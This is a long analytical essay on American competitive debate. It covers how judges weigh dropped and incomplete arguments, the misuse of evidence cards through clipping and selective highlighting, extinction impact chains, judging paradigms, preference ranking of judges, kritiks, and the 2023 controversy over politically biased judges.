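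Which policy gives more accurate decisions depends on whether the judge or the debaters make worse mistakes. The debaters' answers may well be a better guide than the judge's opinion if the judge knows little about the subject or has strong prejudices. But tech over truth also requires a well-informed judge to ignore useful knowledge, even when the debaters are rushed.

### How complete must an argument be?

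All judges already refuse to vote for some unanswered arguments, according to the National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, an essay by the coach Bryce Piotrowski. The essay is about Public Forum, an American school debate format designed for the general public to understand. Piotrowski imagines a team claiming, without evidence, that data centres use so much water that they will destroy the environment and cause extinction. Their opponents never answer this but are ahead on everything else. A judge who would still vote for the opponents has accepted that judges should sometimes intervene. For judges who wouldn't, Piotrowski shortens the argument step by step until it is just "Data centers → extinction!" He argues that at some point every reasonable judge will stop counting it as an argument.

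This shows that judges need some threshold, but not where to set it. A judge can refuse to vote for a three-word claim without claiming to know anything about data centres.

Piotrowski's more serious charge is that judges who try not to intervene end up helping whoever made the incomplete argument. At the 2026 Tournament of Champions, a team argued that weakening NATO would lead to Russian aggression, in a case made up largely of sentence fragments. One fragment was "Increased artillery 17-fold", and the team didn't explain why more artillery meant that Russia would start a ruinous war. Judges often fill in such fragments from parts of the source that the debater skipped, or from their own knowledge of the topic. Some let a later speech supply the missing reason and then act as if it had been there from the start. Opponents who point out that the argument was incomplete may be told that they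 haven't really answered it.

Piotrowski would count an argument only if it contains a claim, a reason for it and an explanation of why it matters. All three must be clear enough for the judge to explain them back to the debaters without adding anything. If the reason first appears near the end of the debate, the judge should treat the whole argument as new and ignore it. This would remove much of the benefit of explaining a vague argument late.

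Requiring complete arguments would also let the affirmative answer a larger share of the negative's arguments. If each argument took 60 seconds to make instead of 30, the negative in the model would make 13, and the affirmative could answer them all. Fuller arguments might take longer to answer, but even at 30 seconds per answer, the affirmative would leave only three unanswered. These figures assume that judges apply the requirement consistently. If judges disagreed about what counts as a reason, debaters could not be sure which arguments would count.

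Engel proposes a similar test, in which judges ask whether the debater explained why the claims lead to the conclusion. Judges may reject an argument if that explanation is missing, but not if it is merely poor. A capable opponent could point out the missing explanation, but Engel sees no reason to let inexperienced debaters lose to terrible arguments until they learn to do the same. Engel also expects such arguments to become less common if judges refuse to vote for them than if opponents are left to answer them. Nobody argues that racism is good, for example, because no judge would vote for it.

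But Engel says judges should also reject blatantly false arguments, which are "just unwarranted arguments that sound nicer." The example is a debater who claims that "USFG", the usual abbreviation for the United States federal government, stands for a guild that has no power to carry out the plan. This argument has a reason and a conclusion, so a judge has to know that the reason is false to reject it. Engel trusts judges to recognize such cases and would accept their rejecting a few doubtful but true arguments too. Piotrowski objects to incomplete arguments rather than false ones, so a judge who checked only for completeness would apparently have to accept the guild argument if nobody disputed it.

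## What happened to the evidence that debaters read?

In 1948 a debate magazine published three leading college coaches' lists of debaters' worst faults. E. R. Nichols of Redlands put poor research first. Martin Holcomb of Augustana chose "repeated assertions without proof", and Glenn Capp of Baylor chose sweeping conclusions drawn from too little evidence. In 1996 Southworth assumed that these coaches could no longer complain about unsupported assertions, but thought they might find the solution worse than the original problem.

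### Why debaters began to read so many quotations

In the final of the 1969 National Debate Tournament, Harvard read 32 quotations and Houston read 30. Northwestern and Georgetown each read about twice as many in the 1973 final, and by 1984 Dartmouth and Louisville read 192 between them. Two of the 1984 rebuttals contained 26 quotations, more than all four debaters read in the 1949 final.

Faster speech explains only part of the increase in quotations. Between 1949 and 1990, speaking rates rose by about 60%, but Southworth says the number of quotations rose sevenfold. Debaters must have spent more of their time on quotations, made them shorter, or both. An hour of speeches with 192 quotations averages one every 19 seconds.

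Southworth links the rise to judges who began reading evidence after the round, as nearly all of them did by 1975. Debaters soon noticed that a quotation helps more if the judge will look at it again before deciding, and they came to prefer judges who read evidence. But Southworth adds that arguments were already becoming more complicated and harder to judge without the evidence, so the two changes probably encouraged each other.

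By reading the evidence, a judge can check whether a quotation supports the debater's claim, but not whether the author is right or says something different two pages later.

### How debaters make a card

Debaters used to cut passages out of magazines and glue them to index cards, and they still call a piece of evidence a card now that it is text in a computer file. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of more than 3.5 million cards. Debaters call the one-line summary at the top of a card the "tag". One tag in the collection states that capitalist accumulation "causes extinction and planetary immiseration", and the card cites a sociology professor's journal article.

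Roush and colleagues call the tag a "biased" summary and say that debaters often write it first, then look for evidence to fit. Looking for support for a claim isn't dishonest, but in a large enough literature a determined student can find someone who supports almost anything, so finding a quotation is weak evidence that the claim is true.

The debater then marks which words to read aloud. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) analysed 187,386 cards from summer debate camps. The average card had a 14-word tag and 520 words of source text, of which debaters had underlined 198. At 318 words a minute, a speaker can fit five average cards into a nine-minute speech if they read them in full, or thirteen if they read only the tags and the underlined words. Debaters usually cut further, highlighting some of the underlined words and skipping the rest.

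*The Wild World of Policy Debate* gives an example of how highlighting can change a sentence's meaning. The original author wrote, "I have suggested that health policies often fail", and blamed this on policymakers' failure to acknowledge the fantasies behind their work. Debaters highlighted the sentence so that it read "policies fail because the fantasmatic foundations of policymaking are not acknowledged." This saved time, but it also removed "I have suggested that", "health" and "often", so the judge heard a tentative claim about many health policies as a flat statement about policies in general.

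In another case, the same speaker's team used the word "reservation" in a debate, and the opponents read a card to show that the word was offensive. The source had criticized the phrase "off the reservation", but the opponents had shrunk "off the" to tiny print and highlighted only "reservation". The speaker's team, who were beginners at the time, didn't notice, though the full phrase was still on the page.

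The speaker says everyone knows these fragments aren't real evidence but accepts them because both teams use them. This is one person's view, and Roush and Balaji don't measure how often highlighting changes an author's meaning. Some cutting is harmless, since an author's digressions can be dropped without misrepresenting the argument.

### From exaggeration to fabrication

Some ways of misusing evidence carry much harsher penalties than others. The table lists the penalties in the National Speech & Debate Association's 2025–26 manual.

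| Practice | What the debater does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated tag | Claims more in the summary than the quotation supports | None specified |
| Selective highlighting | Reads only the useful words but leaves the rest visible | None, if the marking is clear |
| Ellipsis | Replaces part of the source text with dots | Loss and zero speaker points |
| Clipping | Claims to have read highlighted words that they skipped | Loss and zero speaker points |
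| Straw argument | Presents a view the author was attacking as the author's own | Loss and zero speaker points |
| Distortion | Adds or deletes words in the text so that the author's conclusion changes significantly | Loss and disqualification |
| Non-existent evidence | Cannot produce the source, or cites one that does not contain the evidence | Loss and, usually, disqualification |

A debater can be thrown out of the tournament for deleting the word "not" from a card, but leaving "often" on the card and skipping it when reading aloud probably breaks no rule. The association relies on opponents to notice the omission and explain why it matters, and they may have only a few seconds for each card.

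Other leagues set stricter limits. NCFCA's *Evidence Distortion* (2025) forbids changing "might" to "will". It also forbids quoting part of a passage so that it no longer matches the author's position in the whole article, unless the debater makes the difference clear. By this standard, the cut to the health policy sentence looks much harder to defend.

Small changes to evidence are hard to classify under any rule. *the growing need for evidence ethics in debate*, an essay on a student website, gives a hypothetical example in which a source describes a sinkhole as "harmful, causing $100,000 of property loss". A debater rewrites this as $100,000 of "[devastating]" property loss. The figure is correct and the brackets show that the debater added the word, but the loss now sounds worse. The essay concludes that debaters should avoid such changes, even though calling them fabrication may seem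 absurd.

Clipping is also hard to detect, because the text in front of the judge is accurate and someone has to notice the missing words while the speaker reads at 300 words a minute. A speaker who skips a third of the highlighted text gets credit for all of it and has time for more cards. National Debate Tournament's *Clipping*, a proposed rule for college debate, would define clipping as skipping five or more words more than once in a speech, or repeatedly skipping a word or two. It would also cover reading so unclearly that nobody could understand the words.

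Rules on evidence came long after debaters began reading large numbers of quotations. The National Debate Coaches Association's *Cheaters Shouldn't Prosper* said clipping persisted mostly because there was no official position against it. The National Speech & Debate Association introduced optional evidence rules in the 2013–14 season. The 3NR's *how to never clip cards a guide for debaters* (2014) described misrepresented evidence as a major issue of the previous few seasons and warned that careless students could face accusations.

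### Who checks the evidence?

Enforcement depends mainly on the opponents. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's rules, a debater who suspects distortion, clipping or non-existent evidence can make a formal allegation during the round. The judge then stops the debate, examines the evidence, and gives the loss to the accused team if the allegation is right or to the accusers if it is wrong. Before protesting, debaters must confirm on the association's *Evidence Violation Protest Form* that they understand these consequences.

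The penalty for a failed challenge discourages some well-founded accusations as well as reckless ones. Suppose a team thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the debate. If it cares only about winning the round, it should make a formal challenge only when it is more than 70% sure that the judge will agree. A team that is far ahead therefore has little reason to report even a fairly clear violation. It can instead criticize the evidence informally, and the judge will treat the criticism like any other argument.

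The accusers also need proof. If they say that the other team removed "not" from a quotation, they must produce the original source. A coach can take a complaint about distortion or non-existent evidence to tournament officials, but must notify them within 20 minutes of the end of the round. Nobody can appeal a judge's decision about clipping.

Debaters asked for the "original source" of a card can show a page from a commercial handbook or a debate camp file instead of the original publication. They remain responsible for the card's accuracy, but their opponents may only be comparing one copy with another. Cards are copied so often that removing near-duplicates reduced Roush and colleagues' collection from about 4.8 million entries to about 756,000. A misleading cut can therefore spread to many teams who have never seen the article it came from.

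The association bans private correspondence as evidence because opponents can't easily verify it. This is a sensible precaution against forged emails, but if a student writes to a professor and learns that a popular card misrepresents the professor's work, the student can't quote the reply in a debate.

### Why so many arguments end in extinction

Judges often decide policy debates by comparing the harms each side says it would prevent. If one team warns of a recession, the other does better to warn of a war, and better still a nuclear war. No harm is bigger than human extinction, so competition tends to push both teams towards it. Sounding Out! reports that the first speech in the 2012 National Debate Tournament final, on American support for democracy in the Middle East, contained several scenarios for the extinction of life on the planet.

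The negative team in that final also made an argument that ended in extinction. It said the affirmative's plan would use up President Obama's political capital, the influence over Congress he needed to pass legislation on the Jackson–Vanik amendment, an old restriction on trade with Russia. Without that legislation, it said, the United States and Russia would end up in a nuclear war. As an illustration, the table divides the argument into five steps and gives each a 30% chance of following from the one before.

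| Step | Chance of reaching this step |
|---|---|
| The plan costs Obama influence over Congress | 30% |
| Congress therefore fails to pass the trade legislation | 9% |
| Relations with Russia collapse | 2.7% |
| The two countries fight a nuclear war | 0.81% |
| The war kills everyone | 0.24% |

The final probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.243%. The disaster would kill eight billion people, so the expected number of deaths is about 19 million. A judge who compares expected deaths should therefore reject a plan certain to save a million lives because of a disaster that has less than one chance in 400 of happening.

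The communication scholar David Berube attacked this style of argument in *Debunking Mini-Max Reasoning* (2000). "Mini-max" means pairing a minimal probability with a maximal harm. Berube argues that each uncertain step makes a long chain less credible, and that debaters shouldn't be able to compensate by attaching a sufficiently terrible ending.

The arithmetic supports Berube's suspicion. If each step has a 10% chance instead of 30%, the expected deaths fall from 19 million to 80,000. At 1%, they fall to less than one. Nobody can say with any confidence whether a trade dispute has a 30%, 10% or 1% chance of causing relations with Russia to collapse, yet the decision depends almost entirely on the answer. More cards don't necessarily help, because a debater may have a good source on Congress and another on nuclear war although neither author believes that the first leads to the second.

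Judges should give some weight to small risks of enormous harm, just as people reasonably pay to reduce the chance of a reactor accident. But a debater can invent a chain of events leading from almost any policy, or its opposite, to catastrophe. If rejecting the plan is just as likely to cause a nuclear war as adopting it, the two risks cancel out and the judge should return to the plan's ordinary benefits and harms.

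Defenders of long chains say these give opponents plenty to attack. The Philomathean Society's *Attacking Their Logic*, a guide from a school debating society, compares an argument's premises to dominoes and says "you only have to knock one over". In the 2012 final, the affirmative could have answered that Obama had no political capital to lose. If the judge fully accepted this, the chain would fail regardless of its four later steps.

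But opponents can rarely show that a step is impossible. Suppose they persuade the judge that one of the five steps has a 3% chance rather than 30%. Even this very successful answer leaves 1.9 million expected deaths. The domino defence works only if judges are willing to treat a sufficiently small or speculative risk as zero.

Opponents can also argue that the plan makes the disaster less likely. Ethos Debate, a debate coaching site, describes a round in which the affirmative team wanted to help China with a jellyfish problem and the negative team said this would lead to nuclear war. The affirmative replied that this was highly unlikely. The writer was astonished that it didn't also argue that solving the problem would prevent mass starvation, making China less desperate and less likely to lash out. That would have been good tactics, and perhaps a fair point about China, but the judge would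 then have had to compare two speculative accounts of how the plan would affect the risk of nuclear war.

### Better research, but for what purpose?

Modern debaters do more research than debaters did in 1948. They prepare both sides of a topic, so a student who spends a week finding evidence that a policy works will probably spend another finding evidence that it fails. This should correct some of the bias that comes from writing the tag first. Shared camp files also let newcomers and small teams debate subjects they couldn't have researched alone, though students learn less about research from reading someone else's card than from making their own.

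Eckstein claims that fast debaters value evidence for helping them win, not for being true. In the essay for Sounding Out!, Eckstein likens expertise in these debates to a commodity that people buy, sell and trade. The claim is about how debaters use evidence during a round, so it could be true even if they are good researchers. They may read the weaker of two studies even when they know which is better.

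*flowsheet logic and notecard logic*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a harsher criticism. The writer, whose school friends were serious debaters, recalls that a speaker couldn't even say that water is wet without a card to prove it, and suspects that debate damaged some of their reasoning. The claim about cards is exaggerated, since debaters do win with unsourced arguments. The suspicion about reasoning is based on one group of friends, with no comparison group.

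Roush and colleagues are more favourable. They say debaters judge a card by whether it supports its tag, how credible its author is and how well it stands up to likely replies. This is compatible with Eckstein's account if those qualities matter mainly when an opponent has time to challenge the card, because a bad card that nobody challenges can be as useful as a good one.

Researchers could test how often this happens. Roush and colleagues used a language model to rate 85,600 cards for qualities such as the author's credibility and the strength of the reasoning, and they suggest comparing such ratings with debate results. They caution that they haven't checked the ratings against expert judges on a large scale. If teams with better-supported cards beat equally skilled opponents more often, that would count against Eckstein's claim.

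## How do debaters adapt to, choose and change the judge's standard?

Judges disagree about what a team has to do to win, so a piece of quoted evidence that decides the debate for one judge may hardly matter to another. Debaters call a judge's view of this a judging paradigm. A team that knows the judge's paradigm can adapt its speeches to it. The team may also be able to avoid that judge, or persuade the judge during the round to use a different standard.

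### Five judging paradigms

In *Judging paradigms*, a thesis that traces judging philosophies from 1915, Cox (1983) describes the critic judge and the issues judge as the two oldest models. The critic judge votes for the team that shows more skill in oral argument, so debaters have good reason to polish their delivery. The issues judge votes for the side that better defended its position on the topic.

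In policy debate, judging by issues came to mean checking a list called the stock issues. The affirmative must show that a serious problem exists, that present policies won't solve it, that the plan would, and that the plan falls within the topic. Corbit (2017), in *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment*, compares the affirmative to a prosecutor who puts the existing system on trial. The negative may need to create doubt on only one point, so it looks for the weakest. Zarefsky, in *Argumentation in the tradition of speech communication studies*, recalls that stock issues were once "all there was," so nobody thought of them as a paradigm.

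David Zarefsky, who coached a Northwestern team to the 1974 National Debate Tournament title, proposed an alternative called hypothesis testing. The judge doubts the topic at first, as a scientist doubts a hypothesis, and accepts it only if it survives the negative's attempts to refute it. Goodnight and Mitchell (2008) explain in *Forensics as Scholarship* that the aim was to produce knowledge people could act on with more confidence because it had passed such a test.

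Of the five paradigms, hypothesis testing comes closest to asking whether the topic is true. But it also became a justification for tactics that many critics of debate dislike. Researchers can test a hypothesis in several unrelated ways, so by analogy the negative could raise objections that contradicted one another, then abandon the ones that failed. Because one surviving objection might be enough, the negative had reason to raise as many as possible and to speak fast. Goodnight and Mitchell say that people came to identify hypothesis testing with these practices, and that Zarefsky's original reasons for it receded. Even when nobody exploits the test, a judge who demands more proof before accepting a topic will more often reject a true one.

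Allan Lichtman and Daniel Rohrer, two of Zarefsky's critics, wanted judges to compare policies instead. The judge acts like a legislator and chooses the policy with the better balance of advantages and disadvantages. The negative must defend either the present system or a counterplan, so that the judge has something to compare with the plan. This suits most policy topics, because governments have to choose between imperfect options. It is also the standard that gives debaters a reason to present extinction scenarios.

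A tabula rasa judge isn't committed to any of these models and lets the debaters argue about which one to use. Robert Rowland criticized this approach in the *Journal of the American Forensic Association* in 1984. Walter Ulrich defended it as a form of dialectic, in which opponents work towards a conclusion by criticizing each other's claims, and Rowland wrote a response. The two had already disagreed in 1982 about how to choose between models, with Rowland stressing general standards and Ulrich flexibility.

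Ulrich's position is attractive because it seems arbitrary to let debaters argue about everything except how the judge should decide. But the judge still needs a way to tell who won the argument about how to decide. Other critics in the 1980s complained that judges who took their standards from the debaters could no longer act as critics of what the debaters did.

A debater writing for Ethos Debate describes a round in which the judge, a former debater, announced beforehand that anything was acceptable if the teams could support it. The negative team persuaded the judge to ignore the affirmative's plan and vote for whichever team had been more vocal about racial injustice. It also persuaded the judge to give all four speakers a perfect score.

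### One round, five judges

An invented round on national health insurance shows how much the paradigm can matter. The affirmative proves that people are dying for lack of insurance, that present law won't help them and that a federal scheme would. The negative argues that public insurance of any kind leads to long and sometimes fatal waits for treatment, and that the states would run public insurance better than the federal government.

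The affirmative shows that the new coverage would save more lives than would be lost to the waits. It also says that the negative can't both oppose public insurance and recommend it, and that a team that contradicts itself should lose. The negative never responds to this, and the affirmative never disputes that the states would do a better job. The negative's speakers are clearer and more persuasive throughout.

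| Judge | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Critic of skill | Negative | Its speakers argued better |
| Judge of issues | Affirmative | It proved the problem, the failure of present law and the value of its plan |
| Hypothesis tester | Negative | The topic says the federal government should act, and the states would do it better |
| Comparer of policies | Affirmative | The negative defended no consistent alternative, and the plan beats the present system |
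| Tabula rasa | Affirmative | It said that contradictory teams should lose, and the negative dropped the argument |

Real judges with the same paradigm might disagree about some of these. For example, a judge who compares policies and didn't mind the contradiction could vote for the state scheme. But all five judges heard the same claims, and the claims were equally accurate each time. If the negative had known the judge would compare policies, it could have won more easily by leaving out the argument about waiting times and defending the states.

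### Adapting to a named judge

Debaters often know the judge's standard before the round, because judges publish their paradigms on Tabroom, a tournament website run by the National Speech & Debate Association. The site held 47,168 paradigms in June 2023, according to *What Fox News gets wrong about high school debate* (McCain, 2023). Students may learn who their judge is only a few hours before the round. They then look the judge up on their phones and change their speed or emphasis to suit the judge's paradigm.

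Some paradigms are specific. A judge on SpeechWire, another tournament site, warns Lincoln-Douglas debaters against reading five or six main arguments at "blistering speed". This judge might not penalize opponents for dropping arguments they couldn't realistically have written down, which would remove most of the reward for spreading. McCain, who coaches a team in Iowa City, found a judge at the 2023 national tournament who would vote against any team that left to use the bathroom during the round.

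A team with an eight-minute speech in favour of national health insurance might speak at 300 words a minute to a former policy debater, which gives it 2,400 words for six arguments full of technical terms. To a parent with no debate training, it might speak at 160 words a minute and use its 1,280 words on two arguments in plain English. The content may change too. Elasky (2025) says in *“Debate” is not an activity* that debaters appeal to common sense and traditional values in front of lay judges, whereas expert judges expect a great deal of evidence.

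Slowing down for a parent judge probably leads to a better decision, since the judge can understand more of what each side says. Adapting is a problem when a team leaves out its best argument because it knows the judge dislikes it. The judge then has less information, and the opponents have no occasion to point out the judge's mistake.

Publishing paradigms makes it easier for debaters to adapt to judges, but keeping them private would not stop debaters from adapting. Experienced coaches already know what many judges like, and students without such coaches would have to guess. Corbit mentions this disadvantage when discussing unwritten judging norms. In the same dissertation, Corbit argues that judges should share a single standard based on sound argument, because competing paradigms encourage students to prepare for the judge at the expense of research. The dissertation's main case study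 is one round, the 2014 college championship final between Towson and Oklahoma, so it can't establish how often students make that trade-off.

Judges have also adapted to debaters. Corbit reports that judges at first objected in their written decisions to fast, technical debating. Later they accepted it as normal and coached their own students to do it.

### Choosing the judge

Many tournaments let teams influence who judges them. Elasky describes a system that works in roughly this way:

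1. Before the tournament, each team reads the judges' paradigms and rates the judges.
2. Each team also gets a few strikes, which it can use to rule out particular judges completely.
3. The tournament decides which teams will meet.
4. It then looks for a judge, or a panel, that both teams rated about equally and neither team struck.

Suppose two teams have rated five judges, with 1 as the best score.

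| Judge | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1 | 5 |
| Brown | 2 | 2 |
| Clark | 4 | 4 |
| Davis | 5 | 1 |
| Evans | Strike | 1 |

The system assigns Brown to judge the debate, because Adams and Davis would each please one team at the other's expense and neither team much wants Clark. Elasky thinks the system balances variety and impartiality well, and it does look fair within a single debate.

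Over a whole tournament, however, it can assign many more debates to judges who reward the prevailing style. Suppose there are 20 teams, of which 15 speak fast and five speak slowly, and 30 judges, of whom ten like fast debate, ten like slow debate and ten are happy with either. Two fast teams get a judge who likes fast debate, two slow teams get one who likes slow debate, and a mixed pair gets one who is happy with either. With random pairings, the debates would divide as follows.

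| Judges | Random assignment | Ranking, 15 fast teams | Ranking, 18 fast teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like fast debate | 33% | 55% | 81% |
| Happy with either | 33% | 39% | 19% |
| Like slow debate | 33% | 5% | Under 1% |

Judges who like slow debate make up a third of the pool but decide only about one debate in twenty. Students who want to win may notice this and learn to speak faster. If three of the five slow teams sped up, the remaining two would have to debate each other to get a judge who preferred their style.

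Real teams don't divide as neatly as this model suggests. The available figures describe what debaters argue, but not how preference ranking affects their arguments. Maya Bodnick, a former parliamentary debater, watched recordings of semifinals and finals from 2015 to 2023 at the Tournament of Champions, a leading American school tournament. In Slow Boring's *How critical theory is radicalizing high school debate*, Bodnick reports that critical theory featured in about two-thirds of the policy rounds, almost half of the Lincoln-Douglas rounds and 12.5% of the Public Forum rounds. Critical theory mostly appears in debate as kritiks, which are arguments that attack the other side's assumptions or language.

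These counts can include rounds in which a kritik took one minute and did not affect the decision, because a negative team often opens with several arguments and later abandons most of them. A commenter on Slow Boring also pointed out that the Public Forum recordings were missing at least two debates from 2016.

Bodnick explains the trend as a cycle. Students enjoy kritiks, study more critical theory at college, and return as judges who welcome it in their paradigms. The next students then learn kritiks to win. Preference ranking could speed up the cycle by giving these judges more rounds, but it could have little effect if most experienced judges already vote for kritiks. A researcher could test which is true by comparing how often each judge decided rounds before and after a tournament introduced ranking.

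The most direct evidence that choosing judges changes what debaters argue comes from a parliamentary league. According to Bodnick, its members elected a board opposed to critical theory in 2019, and the board picked judges for the national championship who wouldn't vote for arguments based on it. Kritiks became less common. Bodnick gives no figures for the decline, and the board, not the teams, chose the judges.

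Elasky would like more former debaters from other professions to judge, but not the general public, saying that would be like having laypeople score Olympic gymnastics or review physics papers. These comparisons lead to different conclusions, because a gymnastics judge scores the performance, whereas a physics reviewer is supposed to check whether the results are right. Expert debate judges are better than parents at scoring the performance. Whether they are better at checking the claims depends on what they know about the topic and whether they let themselves use that knowledge.

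### Arguing about the rules

A team that can't replace its judge can still try to change the judge's standard. The oldest way is topicality, the argument that the affirmative's plan falls outside the topic. In early 2019, the Lincoln-Douglas topic was that the United States ought not to provide military aid to authoritarian regimes. Elasky explains that an affirmative might propose only to end arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

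The negative could reply that "authoritarian regimes" means all of them, so the plan doesn't fit the definition. It would argue that this definition is fairer because nobody can prepare for every possible choice of countries. The affirmative would answer that a narrower plan allows for better research. If the judge agrees with the negative, the negative wins, even if ending those arms sales is an excellent idea.

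The topicality rule can make decisions more accurate because it keeps debates within a predictable area, and opponents who have never read about a subject are unlikely to notice false claims about it. But the negative can also argue topicality against a plan it has prepared for thoroughly, hoping the affirmative will answer badly. Debaters make similar "theory" arguments about other practices, as with the complaint about contradictory arguments in the health insurance round.

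Judges' own habits strongly affect decisions in these debates. In *The Tabula Rasa Myth*, Asafu-Adjaye (2021) describes judging a Lincoln-Douglas round in which the negative spent its last speech on topicality. The affirmative spent 25 seconds of its final speech answering the definition and the rest arguing that the negative's supposed harm was good. The debaters barely compared the two arguments, and Asafu-Adjaye voted affirmative mainly because that side's argument seemed much more important. Someone complained afterwards that the affirmative had practically conceded topicality and should have lost automatically. Asafu-Adjaye accepts that another judge might have voted negative.

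Judges also complete unfinished arguments with things they have heard in earlier debates, so a debater may only have to say a familiar word such as "fairness". Asafu-Adjaye wants judges to stop, but admits that a well-chosen buzzword may help a debater win until they do. For this reason, Asafu-Adjaye concludes that tabula rasa "is and will always be just a myth." A judge can try to put aside opinions about Saudi Arabia, but not years of experience with how topicality debates usually go.

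### Kritiks and the role of the ballot

A negative team arguing topicality disputes whether the affirmative is discussing the right subject, while one running a kritik may object to the whole way of discussing it. McCain gives the example of a plan to make insurers cover abortion. The negative might ordinarily argue that this would raise prices, but in a kritik it would challenge the assumption that abortion is acceptable. McCain points out that real disputes about abortion are much more like the second argument. A judge who only compared prices would miss what people disagree about.

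Kritiks can therefore expose a bad assumption that both teams would otherwise have left unchallenged. They are also efficient to prepare. An affirmative may propose any of hundreds of plans, but McCain says that a team can use a kritik of capitalism against just about any American policy proposal. The team can keep improving that one argument all year while its opponents research a new plan for each tournament.

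Many kritiks come with a statement of the "role of the ballot", meaning what the judge's vote should do. In one of Slow Boring's examples, the affirmative proposes a higher minimum wage, and the negative answers with Marxism. The negative says the judge should act as a historian and endorse whichever outlook has "the most explanatory power". Suppose the affirmative has proved that its plan would lift a million workers out of poverty, and the negative has shown only that 200,000 people would lose their jobs. A judge who compared policies would probably vote affirmative. But if the affirmative doesn't dispute the role of the ballot, neither those numbers nor more evidence about wages will affect the decision.

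A team that drops an argument about the judge's standard can lose all of its benefits, while dropping an ordinary argument may lose it one. Experienced affirmatives therefore prepare a "framework" argument, which says that the judge should decide whether the plan is a good idea. In 2001, Caldwell, a Texas high school coach, published a list of such replies, including the complaints that kritiks reject things without offering a clear alternative and that debaters who want them should go to a tournament for kritiks. Affirmative teams use kritiks too. In another Slow Boring example, the topic is a carbon tax, but the affirmative argues that American society is too racist to reform.

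Zompetti and Lain (2005), in *Kritiking as Argumentative Praxis*, treat this as a conflict between two paradigms, one in which the judge asks which policy to adopt and another in which the judge asks which assumptions to question. They look for common ground in "fiat", the convention that lets debaters suppose a plan would be carried out so that they can argue about its effects. Since nobody in a debate can pass a law, Zompetti and Lain suggest that a judge could vote to endorse a process of questioning, just as other judges vote to endorse an imaginary policy.

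Another compromise, which Harrigan defends in *Judge Choice*, is to let judges choose why they vote for a plan. If a team defends foreign aid partly by describing poor countries as a threat, for example, the judge could reject that description and still support the aid because it saves lives. This seems sensible if the question is whether the aid is a good idea.

*The Illogic of "Judge-Choice"*, a reply to Harrigan, objects that judge choice would let the affirmative make careless arguments at almost no risk. The affirmative could offer many reasons, lose the ones its opponents discredited and still win with the rest. The reply also argues that the reasons for a policy can affect its results. Officials who think of aid as protection against dangerous foreigners may well spend it differently from officials who want to save lives. If so, judges can't always separate a plan from the reasons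 for it.

People also disagree about whom kritiks help. Victory Briefs' *Nobody Knows the Trouble I See* defends arguments about race and privilege on the grounds that they make debaters take responsibility for how they speak, and says that students who grew up privileged often find them hard to answer. Bodnick replies that big, well-funded schools often use kritiks against teams that have fewer coaches, haven't read the philosophy and prepared to discuss something else.

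Both may be right, depending on how the team presents the argument. *What We Owe to Each Other*, an essay on parliamentary debate, says that from 2016 to 2020 technical teams read complicated positions quickly to less experienced opponents and refused to slow down or take questions. Judges began to intervene, and the tactic fell out of favour. The essay still defends kritiks that a team reads at a reasonable pace and explains clearly.

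### The 2023 dispute over political judges

In May 2023 James Fishback, a former debater and coach, accused school debate judges of deciding rounds by their politics. His *At High School Debates, Debate Is No Longer Allowed*, published in The Free Press, quoted several paradigms from Tabroom. One judge, a 2019 national champion and self-described "Marxist-Leninist-Maoist", promised never to vote for arguments in favour of capitalism. Another threatened to stop the round and give a loss to anyone who described an immigrant as "illegal". Fishback argued that students who read enough of these statements stop defending certain views.

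The National Speech & Debate Association responded that it already instructs judges, in its training materials, to set aside personal beliefs. It added that the paradigms on Tabroom represent the views of the people who write them, and that schools can read them before hiring a judge.

A month later Fishback published a second article, about a round at the 2022 Tournament of Champions. The topic was whether the government should protect more water, but Matthew Adelstein's opponents built their case around one of his tweets, which had nothing to do with water. Someone had asked for an example of something morally disgusting that should be legal and accepted by society, and Adelstein had answered with racist and homophobic slurs. Adelstein, who considers himself a progressive, says he overlooked the words about social acceptance. The judge voted for his opponents and wrote that a debate community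 without "racist or violent people" was preferable.

McCain agreed that judges who refuse to vote for capitalism do students a disservice, because they take away the most straightforward answer to a Marxist kritik and leave anti-capitalist arguments untested. But McCain thought Fishback had picked a few bad examples and drawn a wild conclusion from them. Some judges at the 2023 national tournament ruled out other kinds of argument. One would hear anything except theory, and another told teams they would lose if their speech contained a kritik.

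Schraub (2023), a law professor and former national competitor, noted that Fishback ran a rival debate league and had quoted hardly any current students. Schraub also distrusted stories about outrageous arguments, having heard one at school about a debater who supposedly won elite rounds by repeatedly writing "Rwanda" on the board. But Schraub didn't dismiss the accusation, because a national champion was not an obscure figure. Schraub called judges who let only one side compete "toxic to the enterprise". In the second article, Fishback admitted to being self-interested and said hundreds of students had since asked to join the new league. A coach writing for the Acton Institute thought Fishback was partly right about the national circuit but wanted conservative students to keep debating.

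Fishback claimed that hundreds of judges were openly biased. Even 500 would be only about 1% of the paradigms on Tabroom, but their share of rounds could be much higher or lower, because some judges work far more often than others. The paradigms in the two articles also differ in whether the judge could still be persuaded by evidence or had ruled an argument out entirely. A coach who judged at the 2023 national tournament was "EXTREMELY skeptical" of arguments for capitalism, but told students that they could win with enough analysis. That standard requires stronger evidence from one side, which is unfair if the judge is wrong about capitalism, but a debater can still try to meet it.

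Elasky argues that debate can correct these problems itself. Teams can tell the judge that a personal attack is a bad reason to vote, and they can strike judges whose paradigms seem biased. The first remedy depends on persuading the judge whose fairness is in doubt. Strikes are more reliable, but each team has only a few, and a judge whom one team strikes can still decide rounds between teams that like the judge's politics. Schraub doubts that a national association could supervise so many judges, or hear appeals from teenagers who are skilled at arguing that they should have won. Schraub thinks this is one reason publishing paradigms became normal, since students who can't be guaranteed a good judge can at least find out what sort of judge they have.

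## Did parliamentary debate and other formats avoid these tactics?

Coaches who disliked fast, technical debating have often started a new format rather than wait for policy judges to change their minds. Two American attempts, the college league CEDA and Lincoln-Douglas debate, eventually took on many of the habits their supporters wanted to avoid. Public Forum has taken on fewer, though it lost its strictest rule within a year. British Parliamentary debaters have mostly stayed on the topic, but fast speaking became fashionable there too.

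### A college league for slower debate

The Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA, 2022) dates its start to September 1971, when it was a regional association for the Southwest. It took that name in May 1974. In *Intercollegiate Forensics in the 1980s*, a 1983 conference paper, Jim Brooks gave his opinion that the founders reacted "almost solely" against the delivery of teams that competed for the National Debate Tournament. Brooks directed debate at Middle Tennessee State University and had judged about a thousand rounds.

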